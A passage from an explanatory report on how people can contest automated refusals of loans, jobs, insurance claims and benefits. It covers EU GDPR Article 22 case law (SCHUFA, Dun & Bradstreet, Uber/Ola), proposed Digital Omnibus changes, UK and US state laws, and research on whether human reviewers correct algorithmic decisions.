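The July 2024 ruling is important because it allows blame to extend to Workday without leaving the employer. If Workday acted as an employer's agent, Mobley can sue it, but the employer still has its own duties. In the Zurich game, by contrast, the decision-maker avoided most of his punishment by using a deputy.

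The claims that survived also don't depend on a prejudiced motive, whose apparent absence reduced outrage in the hiring experiments. Bigman and colleagues asked 225 men whether a company should be liable for intentional discrimination. Their agreement averaged 67 out of 100 if a human had rated the women lower and 49 if an algorithm had, because they thought the algorithm less prejudiced. That reasoning is sensible when the question is about intent. But a claim about disproportionate exclusion depends on the results of the screening and whether the employer can justify it, so the employer can't defend itself by pointing to the software's apparent lack of prejudice.

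### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has gone further and forbidden one version of the defence. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant sued over harm allegedly caused by AI that they "developed, modified, or used" may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers vendors as well as the institutions that use their products, and it is not limited to any industry.

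But AB 316 does not make anyone automatically liable. A person who sues still has to establish a legal claim, and defendants can still dispute what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and how much of the fault is someone else's. Suppose a Californian sues an insurer and its software vendor over a wrongful refusal. Neither can defend itself by saying that the AI acted on its own, but the insurer can still argue that a doctor on its staff made the decision independently, and the vendor can argue that the insurer misused its product.

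It also may not cover the simplest kinds of automated refusal. It defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to produce an output, which fits a language model or a statistical score better than a fixed rule. Cigna's list of approved diagnoses might fall outside that definition. The exclusion would help an insurer little, though, since it could hardly claim that a list it had written acted autonomously.

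### Public opinion and the courts

Blaming the machine seems to work somewhat better with the public than in court, but it does not work reliably with either. In experiments, people are often less outraged when software does something than when a person does the same thing. The evidence that they forgive the institution is much weaker, and some results point the other way. In *Moffatt* and *Mobley*, the defendants blamed the software or its users, but this did not end either case. In California, a defendant can no longer argue that an AI acted alone.

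The two cases are not a representative sample of disputes, and institutions have better legal defences than blaming a computer. Arbitration agreements, missed deadlines and unfinished appeals can end a case before anyone considers who was at fault. These defences work equally well when a human made the refusal.

Public opinion can also influence court cases, since most American jurors, like the 225 men who judged the hiring company, have no legal training. If a case depends on whether a company meant to discriminate, a jury may be more lenient towards one that used software.

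Few refusals reach a court, so even a little public leniency could protect an institution more than a strong legal defence. In most cases the only pressure comes from customers, journalists and politicians. Bigman and colleagues warn that lower outrage could weaken collective action against discrimination. People who have each lost a small sum also depend on collective action to be heard.

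## What does Article 22 of the GDPR give a person who has been refused?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 restricts significant decisions made by software alone. For many of these decisions, the people affected can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A customer turned down on a loan officer's hunch has none of these rights under Article 22, so on paper EU law makes an automated refusal easier to contest than a human one. In practice, it is difficult to show that software made the decision, and then to get more than a second look from the institution.

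### The rule and its exceptions

Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for a person or affect them to a similar degree. Stopping a benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's recitals, the introductory notes that courts use to interpret it, give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant one. An institution may let software make such a decision alone only if:

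1. the decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person,
2. EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or
3. the person has explicitly consented.

An institution that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law sets the safeguards instead, so a government agency may have to follow a different procedure from a bank. The limits are tighter for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

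Lawyers disagree most about the word "necessary". A bank that receives thousands of applications a day may find software indispensable, but it could also hire more staff. European data protection authorities interpret the word strictly in their guidance, and consider automation unnecessary if the bank has an effective and less intrusive alternative.

### One refused loan

Suppose Katrin, a nurse in Hamburg, applies online for a €5,000 loan, and the bank's website refuses her within seconds. A credit agency has given her a low score, partly because of an unpaid phone bill that belongs to someone else with her name. Her income is also down because she is on parental leave, though she will return to full pay in two months.

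Katrin first has to find out that software refused her. The bank should have told her beforehand that it makes automated decisions, but it probably did so in a privacy notice she never read. Under Article 15(1)(h), she can ask whether it made such a decision about her and get "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decision's significance and likely consequences. She can also get a copy of her data. The bank normally has to answer within a month and can't charge her, but it can take up to two more months if the request is complex.

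If the answer mentions the phone bill, Katrin can ask the credit agency to correct its record and ask the bank to have an employee reconsider the refusal. She can send the employee a letter from the phone company and explain her leave. This is more than Mary Louis got from her landlord. But the employee may listen to her, decide that the bank doesn't lend to people on leave, and refuse her again.

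She could then complain to the data protection authority, which is free, or sue the bank. If the authority does not update her within three months, she can take the authority to court. The authority can order the bank to explain the refusal or to provide the human intervention it owes her, and a court can award compensation for harm the bank caused by breaking the GDPR, but none of these remedies entitles her to the loan.

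### SCHUFA and the score that decides

The bank might instead reply that one of its employees confirms every refusal, so software didn't decide alone. The credit agency might say that it only supplies a score. Similarly, SafeRent and the landlord in Massachusetts each said the other was responsible.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, dealt with this problem in December 2023 in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), a case about a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to a person the court called OQ after SCHUFA supplied a poor assessment. SCHUFA told OQ the score and described in general terms how it calculated scores, but it withheld the facts it had used and their weights, saying these were trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ went to court.

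The judges ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. If only the lender's final step counted as the decision, the judges reasoned, the agency would owe applicants nothing under Article 22, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. They also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if nobody has objected.

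Katrin can therefore demand an explanation from the credit agency, and the agency needs one of the three exceptions to justify producing the score. But the court did not define how strongly a lender must draw on the score. A bank that lends to 2% of applicants below the cutoff clearly relies on it, but one that lends to 40% of them is harder to classify, and Katrin cannot tell which kind she is dealing with. After the ruling, SCHUFA said that most of its customers did not treat its score as decisive on its own. The court also left the German judges to decide whether a national law on scoring authorised SCHUFA's practice, though it expressed serious doubts.

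Later that month, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the same reasoning outside lending, to software that the state employment service used to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. It held that the estimate could count as the decision even though a counsellor made the final choice, and sent the case back to a lower court to establish how much the counsellors relied on the estimate.

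### How much the agency must explain

The Court of Justice decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found CK's finances too weak. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, and a federal court later found that the agency had not explained enough. When CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce that decision, the city said the agency had already complied, so CK had to go back to court to have the ruling enforced.

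The Court of Justice held that CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to CK's data. A formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because an ordinary person could not use either. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result.

The agency might tell Katrin that she scored 58, that the bank's cutoff was 65, and that she would have scored 71 without the phone bill. She would then know which fact to dispute. If the agency said only that she would have passed with €300 more income a month, she would know what to change to get approved, but she would have no argument that the refusal was wrong. The court linked the right to an explanation to the right to contest, which gives her a basis for insisting on the first, more useful answer.

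A company that claims a trade secret must still show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice rejected any national rule that denies people an explanation whenever a trade secret is at stake. Idaho had withheld its care formula as a trade secret until disabled residents sued. Katrin may still never see the model or be able to test it herself, so much depends on whether the authority has the time and expertise to examine it for her.

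### Token reviewers at Uber and Ola

Institutions could easily avoid Article 22 if having an employee press a button were enough. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided several cases that drivers, supported by a British drivers' union, had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

Uber had closed some of the drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. It said that people had made the decisions, because a specialised team had reviewed the evidence. The court was not persuaded that the team's involvement had been much more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications the employees had or how much they had assessed, and the employees had not heard from the drivers in person. The court therefore treated the dismissals as automated and held that the drivers were entitled to an explanation.

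In the Ola case, the Amsterdam court found that several of the company's systems made automated decisions, including one that estimated the probability that a driver was committing fraud. This meant that a score could fall under Article 22. The Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion eight months later in *SCHUFA*.

The Uber ruling is valuable because it put the burden of proof on the company, which could have produced evidence about its reviewers' work. The drivers could not have known what happened in Uber's offices. An insurer whose doctors approve refusals in batches, as former Cigna employees described, would have trouble meeting the same burden.

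However, the ruling doesn't bind courts in other countries, and it was based on what Uber failed to prove. A company that documents its reviews more carefully might win without making them much better. Uber was also slow to comply. In October 2023 a lower court found that it had still not properly explained two of the dismissals and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

### What Article 22 leaves open

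These rulings narrow but don't close the loophole in the word "solely". If the bank gives an employee ten minutes for each file and the authority to overrule the software, its refusals probably fall outside Article 22, even when the employee almost always agrees with the software. Katrin would then have no right under the article to contest hers. How much such a reviewer contributes is a question for research on how people check software.

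Article 22 also contains very few rules for how a challenge should work. The GDPR's general one-month limit for responding to requests applies, but the bank could meet it by reporting that an employee has looked again and agrees with the refusal. The reviewer doesn't have to be independent. The article also sets no test for deciding the challenge, so the employee may check only that the software applied the cutoff correctly. In Stewart's terms, Article 22 provides a forum within the institution that made the decision, but no standard.

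Borrowers now have somewhat better protection under a newer EU directive on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. It covers credit assessments that *involve* automated processing, so a bank can't avoid its duties by adding an employee to the process. A borrower can ask for a clear explanation, give her view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. People refused a job or an insurance claim still have to rely on Article 22.

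Enforcement mostly starts with individual complaints, and there have been few prominent penalties. In 2023 the Berlin data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 for refusing to tell a customer why its software had rejected his credit card application despite his high income and good credit score. The Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000 in 2025 over similar failures to explain credit card refusals. Both companies were fined for poor explanations, not for using software to refuse people. In each case, the authority could learn of the failure only because someone had asked for reasons. Most people who get a quick refusal from a website probably try another bank instead of asking why.

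### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. The article now gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with three exceptions. Under the Commission's version, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a decision "may be based solely on automated processing", but only in those three situations. The Commission also wanted to settle the argument about when automation is necessary for a contract, by allowing a company to automate a contract decision even if a human could have made it.

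That second change would let Katrin's bank rely on the contract exception without showing that its staff couldn't do the work. Katrin would keep her rights to human intervention and to contest the refusal, because the proposal did not amend the paragraph that grants them.

The Commission's reason was legal certainty. A lender that automates small loans today runs the risk that a regulator will later decide clerks could have handled them. Applicants have an interest in this too, since many want an answer in minutes, and a bank that had to pay someone to read every €500 application might stop offering such loans.

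Critics thought the proposal would weaken the protection. AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected in *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) to moving away from what it called a general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, argued that a prohibition would become a permission with conditions, and that automated decisions could become the default in credit and employment. The law firm Steptoe, in its summary *The European Commission published its proposed reform of the EU data protection*, also expected the proposal to change the EU's approach significantly.

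The looser test of necessity is the more substantial of the two changes. Rewording the right as a permission changes less, because "only where" still forbids everything outside the three exceptions, and the Court of Justice had already described Article 22 as a prohibition. But judges tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly, and might be less strict with conditions on a permission.

The EU's data protection authorities issued a joint opinion on the package in February 2026. That month the Council, which represents the member states' governments, circulated its first compromise text. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed that the text appeared to remove the new structure for Article 22. The Council presidency considered the authorities' opinion again for the second compromise. The Council's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirms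 that this version "preserves the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions".

The Council of the EU kept the Commission's idea about necessity in a recital. According to recital 38 of its June draft negotiating position, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a company may still automate a decision that a human could also make. The Council therefore kept the form of the ban but accepted much of the practical change that businesses wanted. Recitals guide judges but do not bind them as articles do, so this compromise could leave companies with some of the uncertainty that the Commission had set out to remove.

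Supporters of reform make a similar but broader complaint. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, accuses the Council of cutting back the changes to the law itself, lengthening the recitals and leaving more to the regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv also considers the Council's retreat a step in the wrong direction.

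### A change to the right of access

A less noticed part of the package could affect Katrin more. The Commission proposed letting companies charge for an access request, or refuse it, if the person was abusing the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Katrin wants her data because she wants a loan. A bank could have argued that this was a different purpose and withheld the information she needs to contest the refusal.

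The Council narrowed this too. Its June draft would require a company to demonstrate that the person had an abusive intention. The recital in the February text gives the example of someone who offers to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. Katrin's request looks nothing like that, but the recital also treats "overly broad and undifferentiated requests" as excessive. A person who doesn't know how a bank decided may find it hard to ask a narrow question.

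Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Ireland's foreign minister, Helen McEntee, said it would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights" (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Germany's reported objections concerned other parts of the package, including the cookie rules.

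None of this is law yet, so in December 2026 the original Article 22 still applies to Katrin. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the two sides can negotiate a final text only after that.

### The British alternative

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions more than the Commission proposed. In February 2026 new rules from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. If Katrin lived in Leeds, her bank would no longer need to fit its refusal into one of three exceptions. It could leave the decision to software under almost any lawful basis for using her data. Tight restrictions would still apply if the decision relied on sensitive information, such as her health records.

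In exchange, the bank must give her information about the decision, let her make representations, provide human intervention if she asks, and let her contest the result. These safeguards also cover significant automated decisions authorised by law. The EU's Article 22 leaves the details of the safeguards for those decisions to the authorising law. Britain has therefore moved from limiting when institutions may automate to regulating what they owe people afterwards. This helps people who know their rights and use them, whereas the old rule could in principle protect even someone who never complained.

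The British law also sets a clearer test for whether a decision was "solely" automated, based on whether a human had "meaningful involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful. Since June 2026 organisations have had to give people a way to complain about the use of their data, and to acknowledge complaints within 30 days. The Act doesn't set a standard for deciding whether a refusal was right.

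### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right that applies even when software didn't make the decision alone. If an institution bases a significant decision about a person on a high-risk AI system's output, and the person believes the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they have a right to an explanation from the institution of what part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include many of those used to assess credit, screen job applicants, price health insurance or decide who gets public benefits.

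Katrin's bank could not avoid this duty by having an employee confirm each refusal. But Article 86 gives her a right to an explanation, not to a review, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. It also covers only AI, so a fixed rule that people wrote themselves, like the income averaging in Robodebt, would probably fall outside it.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Part of the Digital Omnibus became law in July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so a lawyer could argue that it already applies. But it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is in the postponed chapter, so a refused applicant probably can't count on it before December 2027.

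## Does a human reviewer restore accountability?

Katrin's bank could take its refusals outside Article 22 by having an employee review each one properly, and Katrin might be better off if it did. The employee could notice facts the software never received, such as her upcoming return to full pay, and judge whether her case deserved an exception. Someone would also be able to explain the refusal and answer for it. Whether reviewers do these things depends on their working conditions and on what they have to check.

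### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the bank gives an employee named Jonas 240 refusals to check in an eight-hour day, which leaves two minutes for each. If Katrin's file takes five minutes to read, he will miss something. More time won't help if the bank shows him only her score. He also needs the authority to approve her loan, and the freedom to use it without missing a quota or getting a bad performance review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets similar conditions and adds that reviewers should train on cases the software got wrong.

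Jonas may find it safer to agree with the software even if nobody punishes him for overruling it. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. The results are consistent with the idea that judges worried less about making a mistake when they could point to the recommendation. An insurer's doctor might likewise feel safer signing a refusal that software proposed than approving expensive care against its recommendation.

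### Do people catch software's mistakes?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. Green concluded that most research gave no reason to expect any of these approaches to work. People tended to accept bad advice from software, known as automation bias, but also rejected good advice. Training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it, and explanations sometimes made people trust wrong answers more.

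Green also thinks the task is unreasonable. Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to judge its predictions. This objection is strongest for scores. Jonas can't easily tell whether a score overstates the chance that Katrin will default, but he can check whether an unpaid phone bill has her date of birth on it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reviews research that found people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

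Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced ones fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

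Other experiments found much less deference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with people at West Point, the US military academy. The rate of following wrong advice was only 9.0% among the public and 3.9% at West Point. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust software's advice, was far more common, at about 45% in both groups. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four gave experts tasks suited to their work, whereas many of the nine used paid online workers who had little reason to check carefully.

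A reviewer may also notice a problem and go along with it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some received advice from an AI that took gender and nationality into account, and the researchers told them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. These participants followed its advice as often as others followed an AI that ignored those characteristics. Participants earned more if the applicants they chose performed well, so overruling the AI could cost them money. In follow-up interviews and workshops, they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. An insurer's reviewer may face the same conflict.

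Field studies show that overruling the software often doesn't help either. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews research on risk scores in American courts and finds little sign that judges rely too much on the scores. In the first randomised trial, which covered 1,891 cases, the decisions matched the recommendations 70% of the time, but showing the judge the recommendations did not significantly change the rate of mistakes. The trial involved only one judge, so it is weak evidence about judges in general.

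In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied a larger group of 62 bail judges. When they overruled an algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most did no better than if they had overruled recommendations at random. The other 10%, about six judges, improved on the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

### When reviewers improve decisions

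The successful judges seem to have used relevant information that the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The less successful ones were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although such an address was a weak predictor of misconduct.

The best evidence that people and software can work well together comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial with 4,681 reports of suspected abuse or neglect in one US county. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For a random set of reports, they could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would later enter foster care. They looked at the score in at least 73% of those decisions.

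Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families as before. The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that, with the score, they did not have to piece together a family's history and could concentrate on the new allegation and what had changed. Grimon and Mills could not legally test the algorithm on its own, but their simulations suggest that it would have done worse without the social workers.

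Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied social workers at a child-abuse hotline where a technical fault had made some of a tool's risk scores wrong. The workers were less likely to follow the tool in those cases, even though their decisions had moved closer to its advice overall after it was introduced.

These workers had the caller's account as well as the score, and the teams in the trial could discuss each case. Their agencies had no financial reason to prefer one answer. A doctor who sees only billing codes, and whose employer saves money on every refusal, works under much worse conditions.

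### How a signature can protect the institution

A reviewer who adds nothing to a decision can still make it easier to defend legally. Uber, for example, argued that Article 22 did not apply to its dismissals of drivers because a team had reviewed them, though the argument failed.

In *State v. Loomis*, by contrast, human discretion helped make a secret score, COMPAS, acceptable to the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court allowed judges to consider the score as long as it did not determine the sentence, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without it. Green points out that this is contradictory, because courts have no reason to use the score if it may not change any sentence, and if it does change some, the judge's discretion doesn't resolve the worries about its accuracy.

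An institution can also emphasize either the software or the human reviewer, depending on its purpose. Austria's employment service promoted its jobseeker algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when the public objected.

If something goes wrong, the reviewer can take the blame, a pattern Elish calls the "moral crumple zone." After one of Detroit's mistaken facial recognition arrests, the police department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. But the department's leaders had chosen to use the system, which the chief had admitted was wrong 96% of the time, and the detective could not answer for that choice.

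Green therefore wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing and get public approval before they adopt it. The justification would have to include evidence that their proposed form of review works. This proposal would put the burden on the people who design the process, but it would also slow down useful systems, including some that make fewer mistakes than the staff they assist.

### American laws that require a clinician

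California's SB 1120, enacted in 2024, requires a licensed clinician to make any refusal based on medical necessity. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes clinicians as already having that role under earlier law. The new law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), adds that they must decide "by reviewing and considering" the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. It covers any "algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer can't avoid the requirement by using a fixed list instead of machine learning. A refusal sent to the patient's doctor must also give the name and direct phone number of the professional responsible.

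Nine states had laws on AI in these decisions by late April 2026, according to Digital Health Insights' *States are circling common regulatory approaches for AI in prior authorization* (2026), which takes its count from KFF. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes their main themes, and Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026), in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*, summarise the newest laws, including one that Georgia passed in May. The rules differ in what an insurer would have to prove:

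| State | Requirement | What it checks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia, from January 2027 | A licensed provider must review and approve a refusal issued with AI | That a clinician approved it | Silverboard and colleagues |
| Illinois | Only a "clinical peer" may refuse care as medically unnecessary | The reviewer's qualifications | KFF |
| Utah, from January 2027 | A clinician must use independent medical judgement | How the reviewer reached the decision | Silverboard and colleagues |
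| Indiana | A professional must read the medical record before an insurer uses AI alone to bill a treatment as a cheaper one | That someone read the record | Silverboard and colleagues |
| California | A clinician must consider the doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and her circumstances | That a clinician examined the case | AGORA |

An insurer could try to satisfy Georgia's rule by having a doctor approve refusals in batches and arguing that a glance counts as a review. California's wording makes that argument much harder. But a signature doesn't show whether the doctor spent ten minutes on the file or 1.2 seconds, the disputed figure for Cigna. California's regulators can inspect the software and penalize each violation, but the law sets no minimum review time, so they would need records of how the doctors worked.

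Some states collect figures on refusals instead. Washington requires insurers to report how many prior authorisation requests they refuse with AI's help. Maryland requires quarterly reports on refusals and on whether software was involved, and its insurance commissioner can investigate a sharp rise. These numbers depend on what insurers count as AI. Cigna's chief executive told members of Congress that AI is "never used for a denial", according to KFF Health News, and the company denies that PxDx is an algorithm. *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform*, from the National Health Law Program, cites a national survey in which about three in four health plans said they used AI to approve requests, but only 8% to 12% said they used it to support refusals.

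State laws also do not protect many patients. Most workers with employer health insurance are in plans that the employer funds itself, and KFF says that ERISA, the federal law on such plans, probably overrides state rules on how these plans use AI. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of claims, but the government has not explained what that means when software is involved. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage do require a health professional to review refusals on medical grounds and to consider the patient's circumstances.

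The Trump administration wants Congress to override many state AI laws, and a December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court. By mid-2026 the department had done little beyond joining a dispute over Colorado's law, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026).

Enforcement may matter more than the wording. InsuranceNewsNet's *States try to curtail health insurers' claim denials, with mixed results* points out that large insurers can easily absorb state fines, though Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania have given regulators more direct access to information about refusals. KFF describes a federal case against a company that ran employers' health plans and allegedly refused claims in bulk without considering each one. The case ended in a settlement that created a fund for the patients.

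### How to tell whether a review is real

Review time is the easiest thing to measure. If a file takes five minutes to read and reviewers average 20 seconds, they aren't reading it. A longer average proves much less, because a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else. Some refusals, such as refusing to pay a duplicate bill, also need little time to review.

Regulators in Europe and Britain have suggested looking at how often reviewers override the software. A rate near zero is suspicious, but it could also mean that the software is good. A higher rate doesn't show that reviewers are reversing the right decisions. Suppose software refuses 1,000 claims and 130 of those refusals are wrong. One reviewer reverses 130 refusals at random and corrects about 17 mistakes. Another reads the files, also reverses 130, and corrects 100. Both have an override rate of 13%. If the institution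 sets a target for overrides, a reviewer can meet it by reversing refusals at random without reading the files.

An insurer could test reviewers more directly by slipping refusals it knows to be wrong into a doctor's queue, much as the mammogram researchers did, and counting how many the doctor catches. It would have to include correct refusals too, or a doctor who reversed everything would get a perfect score. The planted errors also need to resemble real mistakes, and an insurer that chose them itself could make them easy. Small tests are imprecise. A doctor who catches 12 of 20 planted errors scores 60%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%.

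An institution can test whether reviewers use their own judgment by hiding the software's recommendation in a random sample of cases. If reviewers refuse 60% of claims without seeing the recommendation but 98% of similar claims when they see it, the recommendation is determining many of their decisions. The test doesn't show which decisions were right, so someone independent would still have to examine the files. It also takes more staff time, so an institution might use it only for a sample.

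Whoever checks these results should also see the reviewers' workload. If Jonas misses half the planted errors at 240 cases a day, he might catch most of them at 40, but only his managers can change his caseload.

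## What makes an automated refusal contestable in practice?

Even a careful reviewer can't do much for Katrin unless she can give him a reason to change the bank's decision. Contestability researchers mostly agree that an appeal form and an explanation aren't enough to give her one, but they disagree about what else she needs. Since most people never appeal, some remedies instead target what an institution gains from a wrong refusal.

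### What people ask of an appeal

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued that Americans should have an individual right to contest important AI decisions, based on the due process tradition. They compared existing procedures by how precisely the law sets out the steps of a challenge and whether it also defines what makes a decision wrong. Katrin's right under Article 22 is vague about the steps and has no test for a wrong decision.

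The Australian government proposed contestability as one of eight ethical principles for AI. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) studied the 65 published responses to the proposal that discussed contestability or related ideas such as appeals and compensation. The respondents included companies, universities, public bodies, community groups and individuals. They disagreed about what contestability was, but they saw it as a way to protect individuals and expected the same processes as for human decisions. Few of them represented the people most likely to be refused something.

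Ordinary complaints processes can be poor models, though. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's decision. Many found no instructions for appealing, or never received a reply.

Some researchers want institutions to plan for challenges when they design the software. In *Contestable Artificial Intelligence*, Alfrink (2024) studies how to design public systems that are "open and responsive to dispute". Lyons and colleagues describe a similar proposal to involve a representative sample of affected people in the design. In Robodebt, such a group might have warned that people would struggle to find five-year-old payslips, a problem that is hard to fix on appeal if nobody kept the records.

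### Appeals that feel no fairer

Adding an appeal doesn't necessarily make people feel better about a decision. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment on unfavourable decisions to moderate social media content, which compared several kinds of appeal with no appeal. None of them made participants see the system as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control of it. In their written appeals, many participants objected to the goal of moderating content, the use of automation and the system's inconsistency, as well as to the decision itself.

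*AppealMod* (2023) notes that the cases were hypothetical and that participants' appeals could not change the outcome. Real appeals might have better results, since someone who gets her account back may think better of the process.

People's satisfaction is also a poor measure of whether an appeal works, and a better one is how many wrong refusals the process reverses. Vaccaro (2020), in *Configuration and control in social media systems*, found that users were more satisfied when they had settings to control their news feeds, whether or not the settings did anything. An institution could therefore please people with an appeal button that does nothing, and an appeal that corrected real mistakes might leave them as unhappy as before.

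*AppealMod* also describes a trial in which a large Reddit community made some banned users answer extra questions before a moderator would read their appeals. Moderators had to look at only 30% of those appeals, but they granted about as many as they did without the questions. The questions resemble the "informative ordeal" of prior authorisation, because the answers helped moderators judge the case and many people with weak cases gave up. However, answering a few questions is easy for most Reddit users, so the result may not apply to someone recovering from a stroke.

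People who struggle with an appeal may need another person's help more than a better form. *Contestability on the Margins*, a study of public services, found that intermediaries enabled its participants to contest decisions. They helped people feel safe enough to object, write effective appeals and get a response from officials. In India, where the difference in power was especially large, officials might ignore an applicant. An advocacy group's help was also decisive for Monica Douglas, Mary Louis's co-plaintiff.

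*Contestability for Content Moderation* (2021) invited social media users from communities with past moderation problems to design their own process. They asked for similar help: someone to represent them, better communication and more compassion.

### True explanations that don't help

Two papers from 2026 examine whether explaining a model's decision helps people challenge it. Both discuss counterfactual explanations, which describe a change in a person's data that would have led to a different result, such as an extra €300 of income a month.

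For *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) trained a model on 1,000 German credit records and looked for the smallest change that would have reversed each refusal. One applicant had asked to borrow 1,344, and the model would have approved him if he had asked for 1,382. This explanation is true, and it suggests that something is wrong with the model, since borrowing more shouldn't make a person a safer borrower. But it doesn't show that the refusal was wrong, because the model's mistake might be that it would approve the larger loan.

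The paper proves that this problem is general. Suppose a bank should lend to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, but its faulty model approves only people whose chance is between 26% and 75%. It refuses a man with a 20% chance and approves a very similar woman with a 26% chance. He can point to her approval as evidence of a fault, but his own refusal was correct. The paper reaches a similar conclusion about two other common kinds of explanation, those showing which facts raised or lowered a score and those showing which facts were enough to settle the result.

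Freiesleben and colleagues argue that contesting a decision requires evidence that it was wrong by the institution's own standards. They call a refusal "normatively" incorrect if it misjudges the fact the institution cares about, such as whether Katrin would repay, and "epistemically" incorrect if it differs from what her true data would justify at the bank's chosen cutoff. Nobody can observe in advance whether she will repay, so most disputes have to be about the evidence. They identify three kinds of evidence that should be able to reverse a decision.

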